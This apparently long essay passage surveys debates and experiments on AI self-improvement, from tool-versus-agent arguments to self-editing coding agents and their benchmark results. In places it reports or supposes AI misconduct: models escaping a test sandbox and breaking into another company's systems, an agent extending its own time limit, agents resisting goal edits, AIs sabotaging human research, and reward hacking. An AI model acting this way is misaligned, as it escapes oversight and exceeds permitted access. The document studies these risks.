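Yudkowsky replied that a tool AI would be hard to build and wasn't obviously how people should or would build general AI. A route across town is simple to display, but a plan for a new technology might run to thousands of steps, and the software has to select the ones a person needs to know about. Yudkowsky also argued that a planner able to beat the best human methods for solving the Rubik's Cube would have to do original computer science and write its own code. A strong enough tool would therefore do the kind of work that improves AI.

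For recursive self-improvement, the difference between a tool and an agent matters less than either of them suggested. If a tool's goal is "the next model's score on a test of AI research", it displays a design, and an engineer builds it. The new model is also a tool, but it is better at research, so it displays a better design. The engineer adds only the `run` step. This loop is recursive even though a human triggers every call and the software only puts text on a screen.

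The philosopher Nick Bostrom expanded the list to four types in *Superintelligence* (2014). An oracle answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world. The fourth type is the tool, in Karnofsky's sense. Today's products fit these types only roughly. A chatbot is close to an oracle, and a coding agent that fixes a bug and stops is close to a genie. Dots and Muse have ongoing responsibilities, like a sovereign, but on a domestic scale and with limited permissions.

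Bostrom worried about oracles and genies even though they run only when triggered. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists several problems from Bostrom's book, including that an oracle might manipulate its users into asking easy questions or influence the world to make its answers easier to find.

Drexler shows that whether an oracle would manipulate people depends partly on what its developers reward. Suppose an oracle can recommend plan A, worth 10 if the client follows it, or plan B, worth 12. The client has a 90% chance of accepting A and a 50% chance of accepting B. If the developers reward the oracle for what actually happens, A scores 9 on average and B scores 6, and the oracle can raise either score by being more persuasive. If they reward it for how well a plan would work assuming the client accepts it, the scores are 10 and 12, and persuasion adds nothing. Drexler admits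 that competition may still favour advice people like over advice that is good for them. The oracle is equally intelligent and waits for a question in both cases, so neither its intelligence nor the trigger makes it manipulative.

### Why developers built agents anyway

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, accepted that people could build tool AI but predicted that they would mostly choose not to. One reason is economic: speeding up only some steps of a process leaves the slow ones to limit its overall speed. If a person's part takes up half the time needed to make a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed.

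If the model responded instantly, Ana would still need three quarters of her original time for the job she and Ben each did, because she has to read and type. Ben's time would fall from an afternoon to a minute. As models improve, a company loses more by keeping someone in Ana's position.

People in that position may also stop being useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, the programs were so strong that players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now do little more than prepare the openings.

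Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next, or how long to work on a hard question will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it receives. Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof: an agent can behave like a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also compares the best possible systems, whereas developers have limited budgets, and an agent that can take useful actions can also use up much of a budget on wrong ones.

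Gwern uses "agency" broadly enough to include a network choosing which part of its input to process and a program choosing the settings for a training run. None of Gwern's examples requires a system with an aim of its own, and several are research tasks that Drexler assigned to services. Both expected AI systems to take over the work of improving AI, and they disagreed mainly about the form those systems would take.

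### What the agents of 2025 and 2026 bear out

Gwern was right that AI products would become agents. Readers were already saying so in 2023, in the discussion under *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*. One credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the first chatbots, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were turning those chatbots into agents as fast as they could. That judgement looks much safer now. Even Newport, who wants governments to intervene against the leading AI companies, describes agents as a common technology that millions of software developers use every day. Gwern had also expected legal rules and the fear of rare disasters to slow the change, and many agents do still ask before they spend money.

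Companies built agents somewhat differently from how Gwern pictured them. The essay contrasts tools, which learn from fixed data, with agents, which learn by reinforcement. The companies used both methods, first training models to predict text and then adding reinforcement learning, and put the result in a harness. The same weights can now answer a question or rewrite a program overnight.

Karnofsky's default picture fits the chatbots of 2023 but few systems since. His idea that programmers can separate working out an action from carrying it out has held up better. For example, when Muse displays a purchase and waits for approval, it uses Karnofsky's tool mode for one step of an agent's job.

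Yudkowsky's side had expected instructions to cause trouble. In a well-known illustration from 2017, Soares described an AI that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because more water makes it more certain that the cauldron is full. One of the readers in 2023 pointed out that ChatGPT mostly interprets requests with common sense, which is still true of everyday requests. Then in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Riemer and Peter say that the models were simply trying to solve the test, and they blame OpenAI's security. That seems a fair reading, but it also shows that an assigned goal was enough to keep the models working through many steps and past several barriers, without any goal of their own.

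Drexler's predictions have been partly right. As he predicted, the automation of AI research has come well before any machine that completely redesigns itself, and Claude writes most of the code that Anthropic merges. Released models have fixed weights, and developers improve them centrally. But Drexler expected translation, theorem proving and military strategy to come from substantially different systems, and in 2026 a single general model does many such jobs. He also saw little reason for a finished product to contain the means of developing AI, but a coding model sold for fixing bugs can also write the training code for its successor.

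Drexler also thought that general agents would offer "no compelling value". Buyers seem to disagree, but most of the agents on sale have bounded tasks, and Drexler had always counted such agents as services.

### Open and closed loops

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, can describe these systems without mentioning aims. In an open-loop system, the inputs don't depend on the outputs. A toaster on a timer runs for two minutes whether or not the bread is burning. In a closed-loop system, the outputs affect later inputs. A thermostat turns on the heating, the room warms up, and the new temperature determines what the thermostat does next.

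*Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* applies the distinction to AI. An open-loop system may be very good at a task, but someone else has to improve it. A closed-loop system can improve because it receives information about how well its actions worked. The essay adds that two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when someone connects them. For example, a model that writes code and a program that tests code are each open-loop, but they form a closed loop if a harness passes the code to the tests and the test results back to the model.

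A person can also close the loop, as when an engineer builds and tests each design that a tool AI displays, then uses the result to ask for the next one. The essay accepts this and says that even open-loop AI could become dangerous as people keep improving it.

One reader of the essay objected that returning outputs isn't enough. A chatbot's replies go back into its input as the conversation continues, but that doesn't make the replies any better. A useful closed loop also has to return an evaluation of the output. In code:

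```
output = system(task)
system = update(system, output, score(output))
```

Later runs get better because of the second line. What `update` changes determines whether the result is a retry or a lasting improvement. The loop becomes recursive if the system does the updating itself. The AI Scientist's endless relaunch had only the first line, because no evaluation came back. Ana's ten rounds had both, even though she started every call.

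Feedback of this kind is common in industry. According to the same discussion, factories have used neural networks in closed-loop controllers since the mid-1990s, and engineers limit how far and how fast a controller may change each setting. Unlike a controller that can only open and close a valve within those limits, a coding agent with permission to edit its own harness can rewrite the rule by which it decides.

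## Whether an AI would improve itself without being asked

A coding agent with permission to edit its own harness could do so during any job. Suppose Ben asks one to speed up his company's tests, and partway through it rewrites its own search tool, because a better tool will make this job and later ones faster. Ben didn't ask for that change. If the agent went on to rewrite its memory, instructions and stopping rule, with nothing to tell it when to finish, this would be open-ended self-modification, in which a system changes itself for its own ends, without being asked and with no set stopping point.

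People ordered the improvement in Weco's eight-day run, so it isn't an example of an AI improving itself without being asked. No one asked The AI Scientist to relaunch itself endlessly, but the relaunching served no purpose and improved nothing.

An AI's goals can initially come from someone else. Ben chose the goal of faster tests, and the agent chose to change itself to reach it. The main argument for expecting open-ended self-modification is that a capable enough system would come to treat assigned goals like this one as its own.

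### A chess robot's reasons to improve

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, presented the argument at a conference in March 2008. In the transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the example is a robot that only wants to play chess. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A capable system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Those actions include changing its own software or hardware.
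3. A change that makes it better at reaching the goal will help with everything it does afterwards.
4. So it has a strong reason to make such changes, whatever the goal is.

The second step is already true of coding agents. The third depends on how much work the agent has ahead of it. Suppose an agent can spend ten nights making itself 5% faster. It then needs 200 nights at the new speed to make up for the ten it spent. The improvement is worthwhile if the agent has a thousand nights of work ahead, but an agent with one night to finish one job should just do the job. Most agents on sale today are given short jobs like this, which is a reason to expect little unrequested self-improvement from them even if the argument is sound.

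Omohundro saw that a change could also go wrong permanently. If it subtly altered the system's goal, every later action would serve the wrong goal. He gives the example of an agent that loves books and, after a bad modification, burns them. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to write down their goals and protect those goals from change. If Ben's agent were like this, the assigned aim would have become its own, and it would resist when he edited the goal file. An agent that reads the new file and starts on the documentation isn't yet the kind of system Omohundro described.

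He doubted that people could prevent self-improvement by locking a system out of its own code. He thought a capable system would treat the lock as another problem to solve, and might build a second agent to do the computing it couldn't do itself. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, leaves more room for prevention, because it defines the drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

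Nick Bostrom later restated the argument more cautiously in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can do something that helps with most of their goals, such as filing a tax return, without feeling one.

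Bostrom includes becoming more intelligent in his list of instrumental goals, with many exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need much intelligence of its own, and intelligence takes time and computing power. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of the brain it no longer needs. A software agent that can pass hard questions to a stronger model may likewise have little need to become more intelligent, at least while the stronger model is cheap.

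Bostrom thinks an agent has a very strong reason to improve itself in one special case, when it has a more or less unlimited goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. A limited goal is not a complete safeguard. An agent told to make 32 paper clips could keep acquiring resources to recheck that it had made 32, as long as checking used up nothing it cared about. In practice, checking would use up computing time, and a deadline would stop it whatever the goal.

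### The improved version as a threat

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in a May 2024 paper that the usual reasons for thinking advanced AI could endanger people would also give an AI reason not to improve itself. He accepts that high ability can go with almost any goal, that most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and keep itself running, and that alignment, the problem of giving a system the goals its makers intend, is hard. None of these premises depends on the makers being human, so an AI about to build a more capable AI would face the same danger. Salib writes of AIs "fearing" improvement, but he means only that a goal-seeking system would act as if it were afraid.

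An AI that tries to copy its goals into its successor may fail, as Salib illustrates with an AI trained to make paper clips. If the successor is rewarded only for the clips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal and the successor will win. The AI could instead have both share a single reward, but they may still learn different values from it. The original, which earned the reward by bending wire, may have come to value bending metal. The successor may find casting clips quicker and come to value casting. It would then make more paper clips, but the original would see its casting as a waste of metal.

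Something like this has happened in small experiments. Researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys anyway.

An AI can copy the formula for its reward, but what it learned from the reward is spread across billions of weights, and Salib argues that it would have as much trouble interpreting those weights as people do. Exact copies would need no retraining, but if the original values the metal that it bends itself, each copy will value the metal that it bends, and they will compete with one another. Salib considers faster hardware a fairly safe improvement. It is also limited, and people would be more likely to notice it because it might involve building a chip factory.

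Whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk of doing so, and align a successor. Salib expects recognising the risk to come first. Most people can follow the argument that self-improvement is risky, and GPT-4 could already explain it, whereas improving AI beyond the state of the art takes rare expertise and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects that an AI able to improve itself would wait until it could do so safely. He predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way", progress will level off for a time at around human ability.

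Salib allows for two exceptions. An AI that can already align its successors would improve itself without pausing, and one that can't yet recognise the risk would improve itself until it could. He thinks both are unlikely. He finds the first somewhat reassuring, because if alignment turned out to be easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too.

The parallel between people and AIs is a good one, but it only shows that self-improvement has a downside. Whether that downside is decisive depends on the size of the gain and the risk. The agent with a thousand nights ahead gains the equivalent of about 40 nights from its 5% speed-up. A 4% chance that the change leaves it with a goal that makes its work worthless by its present one would cancel that gain. If the change would double its speed, it would be worth making even at a 49% risk. A successor that actively worked against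 the original goal would make both gambles worse.

The risk also depends on which part of itself the AI changes. Salib's argument is strongest for retraining, which can alter a model's values in ways nobody can inspect, and much weaker for a change to the harness, such as a better search tool. An agent that edits its harness keeps the same weights and can read the file that holds its goal before and after the edit. Editing the harness is also the easiest kind of self-improvement for today's agents.

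An AI might recognise the risk of improving itself and still do it. GPT-4 could explain why an AI might avoid self-improvement, but it could explain the case for it just as fluently.

### Trusting a smarter successor

Salib's cautious AI is waiting until it can trust what it builds. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, tried to work out what such trust would require. They called the subject Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than oneself. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* points out that if an AI could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor wouldn't be any smarter. The AI therefore has to trust its successor on general grounds, such as "it reasons the way I do, and my reasoning is sound".

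Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014) describes an agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing. Another component suggests alternatives, each with a formal proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid. Replacing itself with a new version is also an action, so that requires a proof too.

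Suppose the new version has the same design. The agent doesn't know what the new version will do, only that it will either take its default action or do something it has proved to be at least as good. To approve the replacement, the agent therefore needs to rely on the new version's proofs. If both versions use the same system of axioms, T, it needs this rule:

```
for every statement X:  if T proves X, then X is true
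```

Anyone who trusts T believes the rule "if T proves X, then X is true", but T can't safely include it. Let X be "0 = 1". Since 0 doesn't equal 1, the rule implies that T never proves "0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so if T proves the rule, T is inconsistent and proves everything. By a related result, Löb's theorem, if T proves the rule for a particular X, then T also proves X. An agent that relies on T with the rule included could therefore prove that any action, even the worst one available, is at least as good as the default.

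Without the rule, the agent can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

They also show, with an example that needs no formal logic, what happens when an agent trusts its later self too much. An agent wants a button pressed, and doesn't care when or by whom or what. It can press the button now, or leave itself unchanged and decide again later. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will be pressed anyway, so it sees no harm in waiting. Each later self reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed.

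Partial solutions exist. The agent can start with a stack of axiom systems, each strong enough to justify relying on the one below, and move down one level with each rewrite. An agent that starts at level seven can justify seven rewrites but no more. Another construction allows rewrites to continue indefinitely, but only for claims about what happens up to a given time, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by then". *Vingean Reflection*, a later list of open problems, describes constructions that avoid both the obstacle and the button problem, though it doesn't present them as final. When *Embedded Agency* (2019) reviewed the results, they still covered only limited kinds of decision-making, such as accepting any outcome above a threshold.

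No current AI system decides whether to accept an edit by proving theorems about itself, and Fallenstein and Soares concede that their formal setting is unrealistic. Developers use tests. But tests have a related limit, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. They consider any automatic check that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed new version. No such check can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a new version that runs the check on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

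```
if check(old_version, this_version) == "accept":
    behave badly
else:
    behave well
```

This version is bad if the check accepts it and good if the check rejects it, so the check is wrong either way. Making the check partly random doesn't help if it must still be right at least two thirds of the time.

The guarantee holds again if the check only has to measure performance on a limited test and the number of proposals is limited too. But Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the score on that test while real performance falls.

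These results rule out only a perfect check, and Salib's argument needs more than that. A check that rejects every change never approves a dangerous one, and some checks between that extreme and perfection are useful. An AI could confine itself to changes it understands, or accept some risk, as people do when they install an update. The formal work supports Salib's view that an AI would have no easy way to be sure of its successor, but it doesn't show that an AI would insist on being sure.

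### Four hard cases

If an AI could verify its successor's goals, Salib's reason for holding back would disappear, and he agrees that the AI would improve itself. He adds that it might gladly accept being replaced if the successor shared its highest priorities. The impossibility results don't rule out such verification, because the AI only needs to find one successor it can check, not a method that works on every possible successor.

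Salib's two reasons for an AI not to improve itself are that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones, and that a successor with different goals would be bad for whatever the AI was trying to do. Only the second would apply to an AI that doesn't care whether it continues. Bostrom argues that software would generally care more about its goals than its survival, since a copy with the same goals can carry on the work. An AI that doesn't care about its survival is therefore more likely to improve itself than one whose goal is about itself, like the paper-clip AI that counts only the metal it bends. If an AI cares about neither its survival nor anything else after the current run, it has little reason either to improve itself or to hold back.

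Rivals make it harder for an AI to hold back from improving itself. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of losing its goal if it improves itself. If it doesn't, it has a 60% chance of losing its goal if a rival improves and no chance otherwise. It should improve if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do so. The rival can reason the same way, so each may improve only because it expects the other to. Salib replies that AIs might coordinate better than people, by showing each other their code or by reasoning that exact copies will make the same choice. He also expected only a few AIs to be capable of improving themselves at first.

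A language model's code reveals little about its goals, however, and Salib admits that the relevant parts may be hard to read. Several companies now sell agents that can edit agent code, so it looks less likely than it did in 2024 that the AIs involved would be few enough to agree easily. Even if they did agree, people could keep building better AIs. Salib suggests that the AIs might then sabotage human research by corrupting data or adding bugs. That would slow self-improvement, but the sabotage would itself be a concern.

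The last case is an AI that people order to improve itself or its successor. Omohundro's argument isn't needed here, because the AI has a reason to do so once people order it to. Salib's argument is relevant only if the AI's own goals are strong enough to make it refuse or do the work badly. In a note, he excludes narrow systems that people might use to improve AI and that have no awareness of their own goals. He calls this use a serious danger but doesn't count it as self-improvement in his sense. The exclusion covers Drexler's AI services, and probably much of what AI companies are doing now. Even if Salib is right about every AI with goals of its own, recursive self-improvement could still happen because people ask for it.

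### What current models have done

Evidence about unrequested self-improvement is easy to misread, because a model will do many things when a prompt suggests them. In Stroganov's *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models received tools for rewriting their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model gets before a conversation. Each started with an empty prompt and could draft a new one, test it in conversations with a model that used the draft, and then adopt it or declare that it had finished. In a third of the 54 runs, the models had no assigned goal and were told that stopping at once was a valid choice.

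In those 18 runs the models still wrote 134 new prompts for themselves. The experiment elicited this rewriting, even though it didn't ask for any particular improvement. Stroganov had given each model an empty prompt and tools for filling it, and models trained to be useful with tools tend to use them. The rewriting therefore isn't clear evidence of the tendency Omohundro described, though it resembles it.

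The results on stopping are more informative. The two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, and Claude Opus 4.5 usually did so within three rounds. GPT-4o declared itself finished in only 11% of its runs. When Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the normal limit of 20 rounds, it reached 101 rounds and was still adding material such as "crisis de-escalation frameworks". The choice of model generally mattered more than the instructions.

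GPT-4o was the oldest of the six models. If more capable models were more inclined to keep improving themselves, the newer ones should have kept going instead. Six models are too few to settle this, and a longer system prompt may not make a model more capable. Still, GPT-4o's endless rewriting looks more like a failure to recognize that the task was finished than a drive to improve.

Another experiment shows that a model can change its weights as well as its prompt. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes an open model with 27 billion weights that, in a single conversation, diagnosed one of its own failures and edited the weights responsible. Its accuracy rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had never seen. Changing a model's weights usually takes a training run. This model did it without one, though it still needed write access to the weights. The researchers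 set up the experiment for this purpose, so it is evidence of ability but not of whether a model would edit its weights unasked.

Tests for unrequested goals are more relevant to this question. In one scenario from *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an AI is organising a climate conference and notices that influential sceptics plan to attend and might disrupt it. The model being tested describes how the AI would handle this, and another model scores the answer for unrequested goals. The scoring instructions list self-preservation, resource acquisition, deception and avoiding shutdown as examples, but not self-improvement. A written answer about an imaginary conference is also limited evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

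During real work, agents have taken steps that nobody asked for, such as the AI Scientist's attempt to extend its time limit and the July break-out by OpenAI's models. Both incidents fit the general pattern Omohundro predicted for systems pursuing an assigned goal. But neither system made itself better at later tasks, so the incidents are weak evidence for unprompted self-improvement. They don't establish whether a current model has ever set out to improve itself during other work.

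An AI's attempt to improve itself without being asked might not look unusual. The coding agent that saved a debugging script on Tuesday did this, and many developers would be pleased. To tell whether it was the start of open-ended self-improvement, they would need a record of what the agent changed next and whether it stopped when the repair was done.

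## Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent that can edit its own code needs a way to decide which edits to keep. *Gödel Machines* (2003), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, proposed that a machine may rewrite itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Later systems replaced the proof with tests, which made self-rewriting practical but left open whether the rewritten agents also get better at rewriting.

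### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs. One works on whatever task people gave the machine, and the other searches for proofs about the machine itself. Its axioms describe the hardware, the original software, the environment as far as anyone knows it, and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine is doing. The search generates possible rewrites and attempted proofs until it proves a statement of this form:

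```
utility(rewrite now)  >  utility(keep the code and go on searching)
```

The machine then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher. The right-hand side covers every rewrite the machine might find later, so the proof also shows that it isn't worth waiting for a better one. The proof doesn't need the exact value of either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that a rewrite is worth making if it takes a moment and doubles the speed of a routine the machine will use for years. The machine can even change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old one.

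This design closely follows Good's loop, because a better proof searcher can find the next improvement sooner. Someone has to start the machine only once.

Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. The search he suggests runs programs that write proofs, and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks as the program gets longer. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10^20 of the time, so a proof it could finish in one second if run alone could take about three trillion years. The search is still optimal in a sense that computer scientists often use, because that sense ignores constant factors, even one as large as 10^20.

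Nobody could supply the axioms for an agent built on a language model either. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool for running tests. Whether this apparently useful tool helps a coding agent depends on the task and on how developers trained the model, and a tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. No known set of axioms is enough to prove whether the tool will help. It is much easier to install it, run the agent on some tasks, and count how many it solves.

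### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system uses such counts in place of proofs. It began with a simple coding agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with frozen weights, a tool for running commands, and an editing tool that could only view or overwrite whole files. Each round had four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, studies the log of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
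3. The parent makes that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the copy on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive is there because the route to a very good agent may pass through a worse one. The program prefers parents with high scores and few working children:

```
weight = 1 / (1 + exp(-10 * (score - 0.5)))  *  1 / (1 + children)
```

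Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of the tasks and has no children, so its weight is 0.5. Another also solves 50% but has four children, which lowers its weight to 0.1. The third solves only 20% and has no children, for a weight of about 0.05. The program will still pick the weak agent about 7% of the time. In the main run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

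After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The edits were sensible, ordinary engineering. They let the agents view selected lines of a file, replace one passage without overwriting the rest, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The harness evolved on SWE-bench also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, raising its score from 19% with the original harness to 59.5%. The harness evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well, raising the scores of the two Claude models by only about one point each.

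The prompt for o1 included the benchmark's hidden tests for the failed task, which is a weakness in the design. Zhang and colleagues looked through the logs and edits for memorised answers and found none.

To find out how much of the gain came from self-editing, they ran versions of the system with a part removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
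| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| No archive; each agent edits itself and is replaced by the result | 23% | 14% |

With the original agent as a permanent editor, the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference is evidence that the agents became better editors, and so is the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51% in the full system and 33% with the permanent editor. But the full run cost about $22,000 and the permanent-editor run about $10,000, so the two had equal numbers of rounds but not equal budgets. The agent in the last row simply edited itself over and over, which is what most people imagine when they hear about recursive self-improvement. It made almost no progress. One bad edit damaged the agent that had to make the next one, and there was no older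 version to go back to.

The system also assumes that an agent with a higher coding score will be better at editing itself. In their audit of recursion claims, Chen and colleagues point out that an agent's score can diverge from its descendants' scores. A follow-up system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore chooses which agent to edit by the combined success rate of each agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its descendants solve 60 of 180, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its descendants solve 108 of 180. A scores higher than B, but B and its descendants have solved 55% of their tasks, compared with 37.5% for A and its descendants, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine will usually edit B.

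### Hyperagents

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't change the step that used o1 to choose what they should improve. People had written o1's prompt for coding, where it worked well. The approach fails in other fields because getting better at reviewing research papers, for example, doesn't make an agent better at editing code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, first released in March 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does tasks and another that makes edits, and it may edit all of itself. The editing part began with little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code.

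On Polyglot the hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, much like the earlier system. On a test of predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, they went from 0% to 71%. The starting agent scored zero because it failed to put its answers in the required format, and some of the gain came from learning to do so. The original Darwin Gödel Machine typically still scored zero on this test. A version whose instructions people had rewritten for the task reached 59%, which was not statistically different from the hyperagents' score. The hyperagents had therefore adapted themselves to the task about as well as people had adapted the older system.

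A further experiment tested the editing part directly. The researchers took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and gave them a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They kept the editing part fixed and gave it 50 rounds to produce a better grader. They also tried moving only one part of the evolved program to the new task.

| What the researchers moved to the new job | Typical gain in accuracy after 50 rounds |
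|---|---|
| Nothing evolved | 0.00 |
| Only the evolved task-doing part | 0.10 |
| Only the evolved editing part | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the evolved editing part. It had gained a log of each generation's scores and a memory of what earlier changes had done. In one note, it wrote that paper review had become worse because the previous version had over-corrected. This is some of the best evidence so far that an AI system's edits to itself made it better at making further improvements.

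The size of the gain should be interpreted with some caution because the starting agent again scored zero for failing to use the required format. An editor that fixed the format could raise the score by letting the model use ability it already had. The lead also shrank when the editing part was free to change. After 200 rounds of full self-editing, hyperagents with an evolved start reached 0.64 and those that began from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant. There is little sign that the evolved editors' head start compounded, and Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement.

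### Weco's AIDE²

In September 2026, Srikanth and colleagues published Weco's eight-day run, which used agents that do AI research. Their system, AIDE², has one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a measure of how good it is. The job might be to train a more accurate model. The agent writes a new version, runs it, sees a public score, and tries again until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which covers both the model calls and the cost of running the code. It then submits one version, and the program scores the submission on data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is the average of these hidden scores over all the tasks:

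```
g(a) = (r_1 + r_2 + ... + r_T) / T
```

Here `r_t` is the hidden score of agent `a` on task `t`, and `T` is the number of tasks. An agent with hidden scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 gets a grade of 0.70. If a rewrite changes the scores to 0.86, 0.73 and 0.57, the grade rises to 0.72 and the program keeps the rewrite, although the agent is now worse at the third task.

The outer loop works the same way, except that the code it improves is the research agent itself and the score is `g(a)`. An editor reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the best one. The program grades the new agent and keeps it only if it beats the previous best. Weco used as its editor the research agent that its staff had spent two years developing, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agents under test ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash because testing accounted for most of the cost.

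Because the budget is fixed, an agent can't raise its grade just by spending more. The hidden scores also prevent false progress on the public score. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the best agent on that score, so a loop that relied on it could have accepted them.

Over eight days, the editor proposed 99 rewrites and the program accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the human-engineered agent's 0.749. In two further runs, the program accepted two and four rewrites.

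The starting agent always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into each prompt. The final agent, version 85 (produced at step 85), switched between five strategies, including a cautious one and one that rewrote aggressively. Every five steps, it continued from the best solution with a different strategy. It also replaced the full history with a short summary. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for new attempts.

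The grades depend a good deal on luck. Some rejected rewrites missed the record by 0.004 to 0.007, within the ordinary variation between runs, and a loop that keeps the highest of many noisy grades will tend to overrate the version it keeps. On one task, the hidden scoring script crashed whenever a single test case failed, and the agent's new code in version 85 prevented the crash. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the test when it could have exploited it. Even so, some of the rise in the grade may have come from the repair rather than from better research. The repair also shows that the agent's code could affect how a hidden test ran.

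Tests that played no part in the run are therefore more convincing. Weco used four:

| Agent | ALE-Bench (programming contests) | MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | WeatherBench 2 (improving a forecasting model) | FML-Bench (machine-learning research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0% |
| Version 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7% |
| Version 85 | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9% |
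| Human-engineered agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6% |

Both evolved versions beat the starting agent on every test, so the gains are real. The comparison with human engineering is less clear-cut. On FML-Bench, the three best agents are practically tied. On the contest problems, the human-engineered agent did no better than the stripped-down starting agent, so it was a weak baseline there. The weather test was a single task with three runs per agent. Version 47 had already reached about the final level on everything but the contests.

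Weco also tested for reward hacking, on a kind of task that wasn't in the run. The agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips, and they saw only how fast each program ran by itself. The researchers then put the programs into real training code. They counted a case as reward hacking if a program had looked more than 2% faster by itself but lost more than half of its speed-up in real use or crashed. This happened in 21 of 38 cases (55%) for the starting agent, 15 (39%) for the human-engineered agent, and 12 (32%) for version 85. Nobody knows which edits lowered the rate, but one possibility is a reminder in version 85's prompts that unseen data will decide the score.

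### The ignition test

The same unchanging editor produced all seven accepted rewrites in the main run, so the results would have been the same even if the improved agents had been useless at editing. The seven gains are therefore not evidence of recursion in the strict sense. Strict recursion requires an updated editor to make a better next change than its old version would have made, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey that covers agents in robots.

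An editor that improves each round eventually adds much more than a fixed one, but the difference is hard to see at first. Suppose a fixed editor adds one point per round, for a total of 10 after ten rounds. An editor that starts at the same rate but gets 10% better each round would add about 15.9. After three rounds, the totals would be 3 and 3.31, and a little noise would hide the gap.

Weco tests for this gap in its ignition test by using an improved agent as the editor. One set of runs used version 47 as the editor, and the other used the human-engineered agent. Both sets began with version 47 as the agent to improve. Each editor had three runs of 50 steps.

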